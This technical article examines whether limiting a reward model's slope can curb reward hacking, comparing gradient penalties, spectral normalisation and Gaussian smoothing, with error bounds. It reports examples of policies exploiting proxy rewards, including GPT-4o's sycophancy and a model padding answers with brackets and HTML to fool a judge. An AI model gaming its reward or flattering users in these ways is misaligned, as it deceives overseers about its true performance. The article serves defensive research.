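# Lipschitz and smoothness constraints on reward models as a defence against exploitation

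## What is reward exploitation, and why might a smoother reward prevent it?

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when a machine learning system raises its training score through errors in that score, without a matching gain in what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. In chess, the rules determine the reward. No simple rule can score the helpfulness of an answer or the quality of a picture, so engineers train a second neural network to produce the reward, and that network makes mistakes. One proposed defence, called a Lipschitz constraint, limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input.

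The *true reward* is the quantity the designers want to maximise, which they usually cannot compute during training. The *proxy reward* is the score they use for training instead. It may come from a hand-written rule, a language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained on human or synthetic judgements. The *policy* is the system being trained, and it produces actions, images or text.

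### From a judgement to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three training processes in parallel. In the first, a policy played Atari games or moved a simulated robot, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person, who marked the better clip. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The reward model saves labour because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score by hand. These experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Language-model developers use the same loop with a prompt in place of a game and two written answers in place of two clips.

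Reward models can also learn from demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with preference comparisons on nine Atari games and reported some cases of reward hacking.

Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

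P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

If answer a scores 3 and answer b scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer a about 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction because the difference is still 2. Comparisons therefore determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level. This does no harm, since a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every output correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Adding a constant doesn't change the reward's slope either, so a limit on slope constrains only the differences that comparisons determine.

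### When the score and the goal part company

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o endorse nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert summarises in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the training reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and this signal overpowered the others during reinforcement learning. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in side-by-side tests.

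Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An exploiting policy can earn high proxy scores on new prompts too, so a held-out test that uses the same proxy won't detect the exploitation. Detecting it requires measuring the true reward, and having people judge every stage of a training run is expensive.

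Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose output they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised a language model against one small model at a time and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

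They optimised the proxy score either with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score rises while the gold score falls.

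The curves had a regular shape. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved. Gao and colleagues fitted:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later and more gently. The best-of-n formula also fit the results at n = 60,000, although the researchers had chosen it using only data up to n = 1,000.

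The design's inventors acknowledged that it covers only the gap between a reward model and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. It is still in use, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, each extra unit of divergence that a developer wants to use safely requires about 2.7 times as much data.

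Their theory also assigns every answer an independent random reward, so comparisons in the dataset give no information about answers outside it. The smoothness assumption, by contrast, is that similar answers deserve similar rewards. If it holds, a judgement on one answer is also evidence about answers like it, and a reward model that scores similar answers very differently is probably wrong about some of them.

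The standard defence is a *KL penalty*, a cost on the divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually the initial one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at any given divergence, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Smoothness constraints mostly leave the policy free to move away from the reference policy, and are meant to remove exploitable errors from the reward model instead.

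### What "smooth" means

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has L = 3, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart.

The *local slope* is the length (norm) of the function's gradient at one point. For f(x) = x², it is 4 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. The steepest slope between −2 and 2 is 4, so L = 4 on that interval. Over the whole real line the slope grows without bound, so no L exists. A gradient penalty acts on the local slope only at sampled inputs, while spectral normalisation bounds L for each layer and hence for the whole network.

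A function is *beta-smooth* when its gradient is Lipschitz with constant beta. This limits how quickly the slope can change, but not how steep it can be. The straight line f(x) = 100x is beta-smooth with beta = 0, even though its slope is 100 everywhere. The V-shaped function f(x) = |x| has a slope of magnitude only 1, but it is not beta-smooth for any beta because it has a kink at zero.

All three definitions require a way to measure the distance between inputs. For images, an obvious choice is the difference between their pixels, though this may match human perception poorly. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between two paragraphs of text.

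There is a further ambiguity, since researchers apply the word "smooth" to three different functions:

- **The proxy reward as a function of its input.** Does the score jump when one pixel or one word changes?
- **The expected proxy reward as a function of the policy's parameters.** Does the average score drop when somebody nudges the policy's weights?
- **The true reward as a function of the output.** Does the real value of an answer change sharply between similar answers?

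Smoothness of the reward in its input does not guarantee smoothness of the expected reward in the policy's parameters, or vice versa. Suppose the output is a single number, and the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. This reward jumps at the threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Now let the policy draw its output from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and let training adjust the mean. The expected reward changes gradually as the mean moves, with a slope that never exceeds 0.4, because it averages over outputs on both sides of the threshold. Conversely, if the reward equals the output, and the output is 1,000 times a parameter, the reward has slope 1 in its input but the expected reward has slope 1,000 in the parameter.

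In the literature, "reward sharpness" can also mean either how far the reward falls under a small worst-case change to the input or how far it falls under such a change to the policy's parameters. Engineers can change both kinds of sharpness, but no training method changes the smoothness of the true reward, which is a property of the task.

### The steep-peak hypothesis

The case for smoothness starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier gives a confidently wrong answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in image generators is the same phenomenon. In the methods they study, training computes which small pixel changes would raise the reward model's score and adjusts the generator to make them. An attacker on a classifier does nearly the same calculation.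 On this view, the reward model has narrow, steep peaks where a tiny change raises the score a lot without visibly improving the image, and training moves the generator toward them. Limiting how steeply the score can change would remove these peaks.

If the true reward changes slowly between similar outputs, a steep peak in the proxy reward must be an error. For example, if the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the true rewards of two outputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. A proxy that scores them 5 points apart therefore overstates the difference by at least 4.8, and we can tell this without seeing the true reward of either output. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) base their theory for language models on this step in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also report what looks like an example of such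 an error. A small model, trained on school mathematics with a slightly larger model as judge, learned to fill its answers with surplus brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell.

Kim and Sim also report correlational evidence. They fine-tuned an image generator against one reward model and tracked how much the reward dropped under a small worst-case change to the image, and how two other reward models scored the same images. Larger drops, which indicate a sharper reward, went with lower scores from the other two models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This evidence is only suggestive, because the other two models are themselves learned proxies for human judgement, and two quantities that both drift over a training run will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

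The hypothesis has two weak points, and Ackermann and colleagues concede both. One is that the proxy's errors may be broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. Suppose it adds 0.01 points per word. Any reasonable Lipschitz limit permits such a small slope, but a policy that pads its answers with 1,000 words still gains 10 points without improving them. The flattery in GPT-4o looks more like this kind of error than a peak.

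Some cases are hard to classify as either a steep peak or a wide plateau. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised one measure of a judge's approval from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. This may be a steep peak if we count the words edited, but it is a wide plateau if we count all the texts that could use such vocabulary.

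The other weakness of this argument is that the true reward may itself change sharply between similar answers. Changing one digit can make a correct sum incorrect, and a reward model that is too smooth to score the two sums very differently will be less accurate.

### Frozen rewards and retrained ones

Whether a steep peak does lasting damage also depends on how long it stays in place. In the gold-reward experiments, the researchers trained the reward model once and kept it fixed while optimising against it, so any error remained exploitable for the whole run. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, and reported that this prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues did not test repeated retraining, but their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance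 d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

Adversarial imitation learning retrains the reward continually, using recordings of an expert rather than comparisons. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and its output serves as the reward, so the policy gets more reward by looking more like the expert. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, stress that this reward is non-stationary, because the discriminator learns at the same time as the policy. If the policy drifts into odd behaviour that scores well, the next updates train the discriminator to recognise that behaviour as the policy's, and its score tends to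 fall.

The problem is different in adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator can become too good at telling the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The reward can then change abruptly, both across inputs and from one update to the next, which makes it hard to learn from. Blondé and colleagues favour limiting the reward's slope mainly because this keeps the policy's estimates of future reward from varying wildly. The same limit has to do more when the reward model is frozen, because the policy trains on the same errors throughout and no updates correct them.

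## How do gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and smoothing limit a reward's slope?

Engineers can limit a reward model's slope by adding a term to its training loss, by rescaling its weights, or by averaging its score over noisy copies of each input. The loss term and the rescaling come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's score works much like a reward, because training adjusts the generator to raise it. The averaging comes from attempts to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples.

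### Gradient penalties

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, were working on a type of GAN whose theory requires a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Earlier versions enforced this by clipping every weight to a narrow range. In their tests, clipped discriminators learned functions that were far too simple, and the training gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They dropped the clipping and penalised the slope directly:

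loss = ordinary training loss + λ · E[(‖∇r(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here r is the network's score, and ∇r(x̂) is its gradient with respect to the input x̂, not the weights. E is an average over sampled inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments. Each update works as follows:

1. Take a real example x and a generated example x̃, draw a random number ε between 0 and 1, and form the blend x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.
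2. Run the network on x̂ and backpropagate from the score to the input, which gives ∇r(x̂).
3. Take the length of that gradient, subtract 1, square the result and multiply it by λ.
4. Add this to the ordinary loss and backpropagate again, this time to the weights.

The same procedure works on a reward. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, trained discriminators on five consecutive frames of a simulated character's pose and used their average score as the reward. They applied the gradient penalty to blends of the reference motion and the policy's motion. Poses and pixels are easy to blend, but text is harder because there is no obvious halfway point between two words.

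Step 4 requires second derivatives. Take a network with one weight w and activation function a, so that r(x) = a(wx). Its slope is w·a′(wx). Differentiating this slope with respect to w gives a′(wx) + wx·a″(wx), which contains the activation's second derivative. For the common ReLU activation, max(0, x), the second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist. Gulrajani and colleagues trained ReLU networks without trouble. Training failed with the ELU activation, whose second derivative jumps at zero, until they replaced it with a similar but smoother function.

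The software also has to record the first backward pass in order to differentiate through it. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, count the extra work as a full additional round of forward and backward propagation.

The penalty's effect depends on where in the network it is applied. Many discriminators end in a sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4 and is almost zero for large scores. If the raw score is 10 and has a slope of 100, the slope after the sigmoid is only about 0.005, so a penalty on the final output would not reflect the raw score's steepness. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends penalising the raw score. Gulrajani and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the discriminator because it makes each score depend on the other inputs in the batch, while the penalty treats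 each input separately.

### Which slope should the penalty aim for?

Alternatives to the target-1 penalty, (‖∇r‖ − 1)², include a one-sided penalty, max(0, ‖∇r‖ − 1)², which applies only to slopes above 1, and a target-0 penalty, ‖∇r‖². At a point with slope 3, the target-1 and one-sided penalties are both 4 and the target-0 penalty is 9. At a point with slope 0.3, the target-1 penalty is 0.49, the target-0 penalty is 0.09 and the one-sided penalty is 0.

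Gulrajani and colleagues based the target of 1 on a proof about their type of GAN. The optimal discriminator has a slope of exactly 1 along lines joining real and generated points, if the points are paired to minimise the total distance between them. The algorithm pairs points at random, so most of its lines are not the ones in the theorem, but the penalty worked well in practice. A one-sided penalty did about as well. The target-1 version reached the higher image-quality score in 100 trials and the one-sided version in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant.

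I don't expect the theorem to help with a reward model trained on preferences. If two outputs are equally good, and so is everything between them, the correct slope between them is 0, but a target of 1 pushes the network to score them differently. *Input Invex Neural Network* (2021) makes the general objection that a Lipschitz limit allows any slope below the maximum, while the target-1 penalty also penalises low slopes.

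A gradient penalty with a target of 0 never encourages the model to invent score differences, but it also shrinks differences that the preference data support. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap between a correctly ranked pair widens, so it pushes the slope up while the penalty pushes it down, and the final slope depends on the penalty's weight, λ. The slope therefore has no guaranteed upper bound. For a reward model, the one-sided penalty seems the closest match to the constraint engineers want.

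### Why the penalty works only near its samples

*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* notes that if the average gradient penalty is exactly zero, the slope is 1 at almost every point the sampling procedure could produce. But a real training run computes the penalty only at the finite set of points it draws, so a penalty of zero at those points doesn't guarantee a slope of 1 elsewhere.

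Steep peaks can easily fall between these points when inputs have many dimensions, and images have thousands. Suppose the inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the reward has a sharp spike inside a ball of radius 0.1. The ball takes up about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube, so a uniformly drawn point lands in it about once in four billion draws.

Several researchers have therefore tried to search for steep places instead of relying on random samples to find them. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) penalises only the largest slope in each batch, though the batch is still sampled at random. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) starts from a sample, searches nearby for the change that most violates the limit, and penalises the violation there. This resembles the worst-case search that Kim and Sim used to measure the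 sharpness of image rewards. The method covers a small neighbourhood around each sample instead of a single point, but it requires a search in every update.

The penalised region also shifts during training, because the blends depend on what the generator currently produces, as Miyato and colleagues point out. They suspected that this would make the penalty unstable, and found that GANs with a gradient penalty trained poorly at high learning rates. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz limit on the discriminator in their experiments.

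This is a bigger problem for a frozen reward model than for a discriminator that keeps training on the policy's latest outputs. The penalty limited the frozen model's slope only near its training data. As the policy moves away from those data, it enters regions where the penalty never applied and where exploitation is most likely.

### Spectral normalisation

A method that acts on the weights does not depend on where the inputs lie. The *largest singular value* of a matrix, also called its spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so its largest singular value is 2. The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W is the largest singular value of W.

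Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are chained. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches them by at most 6. ReLU never stretches a distance, so for a network of matrices W₁, …, W_K with ReLUs between them:

L ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_K)

where σ(W) is the largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues divide each W by σ(W) every time the network runs, which makes each factor 1 and the whole product 1. To allow a larger constant, an engineer can multiply the output by it.

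Computing singular values exactly in every update would be slow, so they estimate the largest one by *power iteration*. This starts from a random vector u and repeats two steps:

- v = Wᵀu, rescaled to length 1
- u = Wv, rescaled to length 1

The estimate of σ(W) is uᵀWv. Each multiplication by W or Wᵀ stretches the strongest direction more than the others, so u and v turn towards it. For diag(2, 0.5), where the true value is 2, starting from u = (1, 1)/√2 gives an estimate of 1.944 after one round and 1.9998 after two. Weights change little between updates, so Miyato and colleagues keep u from one update to the next and run only one round per update. On small images this took 10–20% longer than a simpler weight-rescaling method and was much faster than the gradient penalty.

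Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this makes the guarantee too optimistic. In the example, dividing by 1.944 instead of 2 leaves a layer that can still stretch by a factor of 1.03. Miyato and colleagues measured layer norms mostly between 1 and 1.05 during training. Ten layers at 1.05 would allow a slope of 1.63, which exceeds the promised limit of 1, though not disastrously. Brau and colleagues note that Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the true norm from above.

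For convolutional layers, too, spectral normalisation bounds the slope only up to a constant. Miyato and colleagues flatten the convolution's filters into a matrix and normalise that matrix, but the most the convolution can stretch an input can differ from the matrix's norm by a factor that depends on the stride and padding.

### Why the product bound is loose

The product assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Often it isn't. Consider a network with two inputs:

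- The first layer is W₁ = diag(2, 0.5).
- A ReLU follows it.
- The second layer is W₂ = (0, 1), which ignores the first coordinate and passes on the second.

The output is max(0, 0.5·x₂), so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. But σ(W₁) = 2 and σ(W₂) = 1, so the product bound is 2, four times too high. Normalisation divides W₁ by 2 and leaves W₂ unchanged, so the output becomes max(0, 0.25·x₂), with a slope of 0.25. The original network already met the intended limit of 1, but normalisation halved its slope because of a direction that has no effect on the output.

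This kind of looseness compounds with depth. If the slope bound for each of ten successive blocks is 4 times too high, the bound for the whole network is about a million times too high.

The bound can also rule out functions that a reward model might need. A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which has slope 1. Its two layers each have a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2, and normalising both layers reduces the output to |x|/2. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that this is a general weakness of plain ReLU networks with such limits. They also cite a proof that residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can remove it.

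Halving a reward everywhere does not change which output scores highest. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing a layer's weights by a constant divides the final score by that constant, so a policy trained only to maximise the score has the same optimum as before. If the training objective also contains a KL penalty of fixed weight, shrinking the reward makes the penalty relatively stronger, and the policy stays closer to its reference. An experimenter who compares a normalised reward model with an ordinary one therefore needs to match the scale of their scores, because otherwise an effect of the smaller scale could be mistaken for an effect of smoothness.

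Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty can work together. When Miyato and colleagues added a version of spectral normalisation with a learnable scale to a GAN that already had a gradient penalty, its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, rose from 6.68 to 7.20. However, they did not test whether anything could exploit the discriminator.

### Networks with tighter or stricter limits

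Making every layer *orthogonal*, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, removes much of the looseness in the bound. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so the bound no longer includes stretching in one layer that is undone by shrinking in another. Engineers can push weights towards orthogonality with a loss term, build each matrix with a formula that guarantees it, or use training steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. Miyato and colleagues argue that orthogonality forces a network to give useless features the same weight as useful ones. In their tests, the orthogonal penalty did worse as they widened the discriminator's last layers, while spectral normalisation did not.

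Image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 now reach between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this size while keeping the weights exactly orthogonal. On ImageNet, they improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any change up to a stated size.

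Brau and colleagues give an example of how steep an unconstrained classifier can be. Around one small photograph, the classifier's lead for the winning class fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. The constrained network they compare it with was guaranteed to give the same answer for any input within a distance of 0.24.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are much harder to constrain, partly because the standard attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026). In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues rescaled the attention layer and capped the weight norms throughout training. Residual connections normally add a layer's input to its output, which can double the bound at every layer, so they used a weighted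 average of the two instead.

A language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required loosening the caps until the proven bound reached 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The loosened network was probably far less steep than that bound allows, since its largest internal activation on a test batch was 160, against 148,480 for the baseline.

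The trade-off was much better for a small image classifier. Newhouse and colleagues trained a network with a bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% accuracy of a baseline with a bound of 7,618.8, and the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly under attack. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the weight caps may not explain all of the improvement. Neither this work nor *LipNeXt* tested reward models. They show that some networks can meet a strict limit on some tasks with little loss of performance, but that a transformer that predicts text loses a lot.

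### Gaussian smoothing

Smoothing leaves the reward model's weights alone and replaces its score with an average:

r̄(x) = E[r(x + σz)]

Here z is a list of independent standard normal random numbers, one for each input dimension, and σ is now the amount of noise, not a singular value. If r always lies between a and b, the slope of r̄ is at most (b − a)/(σ√(2π)), however steep r is.

The derivation is short. Moving x shifts the bell curve that weights the average, so we can differentiate the bell curve instead of r, which may have jumps. This gives a formula known as Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) states in an equivalent form:

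∇r̄(x) = (1/σ) · E[z · r(x + σz)]

To find the slope in some direction, take the component of z in that direction and call it s. It is a single standard normal number, and the slope is (1/σ)·E[s·r(x + σz)]. Since s averages to zero, we can subtract a from r without changing the result. What remains of r lies between 0 and b − a. The expression is then largest if r equals b wherever s is positive and a wherever s is negative, which gives:

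slope ≤ ((b − a)/σ) · ∫₀^∞ s · e^(−s²/2)/√(2π) ds = (b − a)/(σ√(2π))

because the integral of s·e^(−s²/2) from 0 to infinity is 1. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) works through this argument for scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 1. The worst case is a sudden step, so the threshold reward described earlier, with its maximum slope of about 0.4, reaches the bound exactly. For scores between 0 and 10 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 8.

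*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives a slope limit that depends on the value of r̄ and tightens near the top and bottom of the range. With scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, the slope can reach 0.4 where r̄ is 0.5, but only about 0.03 where r̄ is 0.99. A smoothed reward therefore can't have a high, narrow peak. In one dimension, smoothing with σ = 1 lowers a spike of height 10 and width 0.1 to about 0.4 if the original reward is zero elsewhere. A plateau of height 10 and width 10 keeps nearly its full height at the centre.

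The guarantee requires a bounded reward. Bradley-Terry training puts no upper or lower limit on the score, so an engineer would have to clip or squash the score first.

The average also has no closed formula for a neural network, so software must estimate it by scoring n noisy copies of each input. The typical error is at most (b − a)/(2√n). With scores between 0 and 10, keeping this error to 0.1 can take 2,500 evaluations each time training scores an output. The guaranteed slope limit also applies only to the exact average. If r is a step function and we reuse the same n noise samples, the estimated reward is a staircase with n small jumps, and it still has no finite slope at those jumps.

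Smoothing can also distort the score more when inputs have many dimensions. For a convex function with Lipschitz constant L, *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that smoothing changes the value at any point by at most Lσ√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 12,288, so √d is about 111. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a typical input a distance of about 11, and the smoothed score may be for a very grainy picture instead of the one the policy produced. The same theorem shows that the smoothed function is beta-smooth with beta = L/σ, so smoothing limits how fast the slope changes as well as how steep it is. In a ReLU network, neither the gradient penalty nor spectral normalisation limits how fast the slope changes.

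### What weight decay and dropout control

Most networks already train with some regularisation, but this does not necessarily limit their slope. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages a large sum of squared weights. That sum is only loosely related to slope. A 100-by-100 identity matrix and a matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere both have a sum of squares of 100, but the first leaves every vector's length unchanged while the second can stretch a vector tenfold.

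Weight decay caps each weight matrix's largest singular value when the optimiser is Muon, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues explain that weight decay of strength λ sets the cap at 1/λ, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the largest possible update. With λ = 0.1 the cap is 10 per layer, so the product over ten layers can still reach 10¹⁰. The widely used AdamW optimiser gives no such cap.

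Dropout switches off random hidden units during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. It doesn't limit the slope. If 100 hidden units each add 10x to the score for an input x, the score has a slope of 1,000, yet losing one unit changes it by only 1%.

| Method | What it limits | Global or local | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Slope at sampled inputs, without a strict cap | Local | An extra forward and backward pass, with second derivatives | Steep regions away from the samples, especially once the reward model stops training |
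| Spectral normalisation | The stretch of each layer, and so the slope of the whole network | Global, up to errors in the estimated norms | One round of power iteration per layer and update | A loose bound, which can flatten the reward far more than necessary |
| Gaussian smoothing | The slope of the averaged reward | Global for the exact average | Up to thousands of evaluations per score | Blurring of real differences, and sampling error |
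| Weight decay | The sum of squared weights | No slope bound, except a cap per layer with Muon | Almost none | Very different slopes for the same sum |
| Dropout | Dependence on single hidden units | No slope bound | Small | A steep score spread over many units |

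## How much exploitation can a limit on slope rule out?

A limit on the proxy reward's slope rules out large errors near outputs that the reward model already scores accurately, but the error it allows grows in proportion to the distance from those outputs. Two short derivations bound this error for a single output and for the average over a policy. Both assume that the true reward is Lipschitz too, which no training method can ensure.

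### The bound for one output

Let e be the proxy reward minus the true reward, so e is positive when the proxy overrates an output. Let L_proxy and L_true be the Lipschitz constants of the two rewards, and let d now be the distance between two outputs.

Start at an output y₀ in the training data, where the size of the error is at most ε, and move to an output y at distance d. On the way, the proxy reward can rise by at most L_proxy·d and the true reward can fall by at most L_true·d. The error grows most if both happen (or least favourably in the other direction, if both reverse), so:

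|e(y)| ≤ ε + (L_proxy + L_true)·d

If ε = 0.1 and both constants are 1, the error is at most 0.5 at distance 0.2 and at most 10.1 at distance 5. If a good answer typically scores a point or two higher than a bad one, an error of 0.5 is tolerable, but an error of 10.1 could put nonsense at the top of the ranking.

With these constants, an output that the proxy overrates by 5 points must therefore be at least 2.45 away from every accurately scored output, whereas without the limit it could be 0.001 away.

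Extending the 0.5 bound to every output can take a lot of data, because each output must lie within 0.2 of an accurately scored one. In the ten-dimensional cube described earlier, this requires at least 3.8 million accurately scored outputs.

Reducing L_proxy can't make the bound arbitrarily small, because L_true stays the same. A proxy that gives every output the same score has L_proxy = 0, but its error still grows wherever the true reward falls. A low L_proxy can also raise ε. Suppose two training outputs are 1 apart and have true rewards of 0 and 1. A proxy with L_proxy = 0.5 can score them at most 0.5 apart, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

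Developers rarely know ε either. The bound requires the error at y₀ itself, but developers usually measure a reward model's average accuracy, which can be high even if a few errors are large. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines a family of error measures with an adjustable parameter. When the parameter is zero, the measure is the mean squared error, and as the parameter grows, the measure approaches the largest squared error.

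Ackermann and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that steep places raise the training loss. In the earlier example of two outputs whose true rewards differ by at most 0.2, people should prefer the better one at most 55% of the time. The proxy's 5-point gap implies a preference of over 99%, and the formula gives an avoidable loss of at least 0.39 on that comparison. Training can correct this only if the data contain such pairs, so a steep place far from the data does not raise the loss.

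### The bound for a whole policy

A policy produces many different outputs, so a bound on its exploitation has to compare averages. The *Wasserstein-1 distance*, or W₁, measures how far apart two policies' outputs are. Each way of pairing the reference policy's outputs with the trained policy's, in proportion to how often each output occurs, gives an average distance between paired outputs. W₁ is the smallest of these averages.

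Within each pair, the errors differ by at most L_proxy + L_true times the distance. Averaging over the best pairing gives:

mean error of trained policy − mean error of reference policy ≤ (L_proxy + L_true)·W₁

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem shows that this bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because for any two policies, some error function with the permitted slope reaches it.

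A low average error can still include rare, severe exploits. If a policy moves every output by 0.5, W₁ is at most 0.5, and with both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 the mean error grows by at most 1. A policy that moves 1% of its outputs by 50 and leaves the rest unchanged has the same bound, but the proxy could overrate each moved output by an extra 100 points.

Several theoretical papers use this argument. For tasks with many steps, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that total reward changes by at most L·W₁/(1 − γ), where L is the reward's Lipschitz constant, W₁ is the distance between distributions of the states and actions that occur, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times L·W₁. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same duality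 to bound how much reward an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) comes closest to reward hacking, in which training uses one reward and the designers care about another. It bounds the resulting loss by the average difference between the two rewards plus a term based on a relaxed form of Wasserstein distance. It also explains why both rewards are assumed to be Lipschitz. Without that assumption, if outputs vary continuously, someone could change a reward on a set of cases that has zero probability under the data without changing the average difference, but a policy that sought out those cases could lose any amount of true reward.

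*Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, likewise calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable. A prediction can be very close to the actual next state and still have a very different value if the value function jumps between them. Similarly, a true reward that jumps has no finite L_true, so neither error bound holds.

### From distance to KL divergence

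Language-model developers usually track the KL divergence from the reference policy rather than W₁, and the two can differ greatly. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as reweighting the outputs that a generator already produces, and training with a Wasserstein penalty as moving each output to a nearby one with a higher reward. Reweighting can shift probability to a distant output while the KL divergence stays small. Conversely, if a policy moves every output slightly, to one that the reference policy never produces, W₁ is tiny but the KL divergence is infinite.

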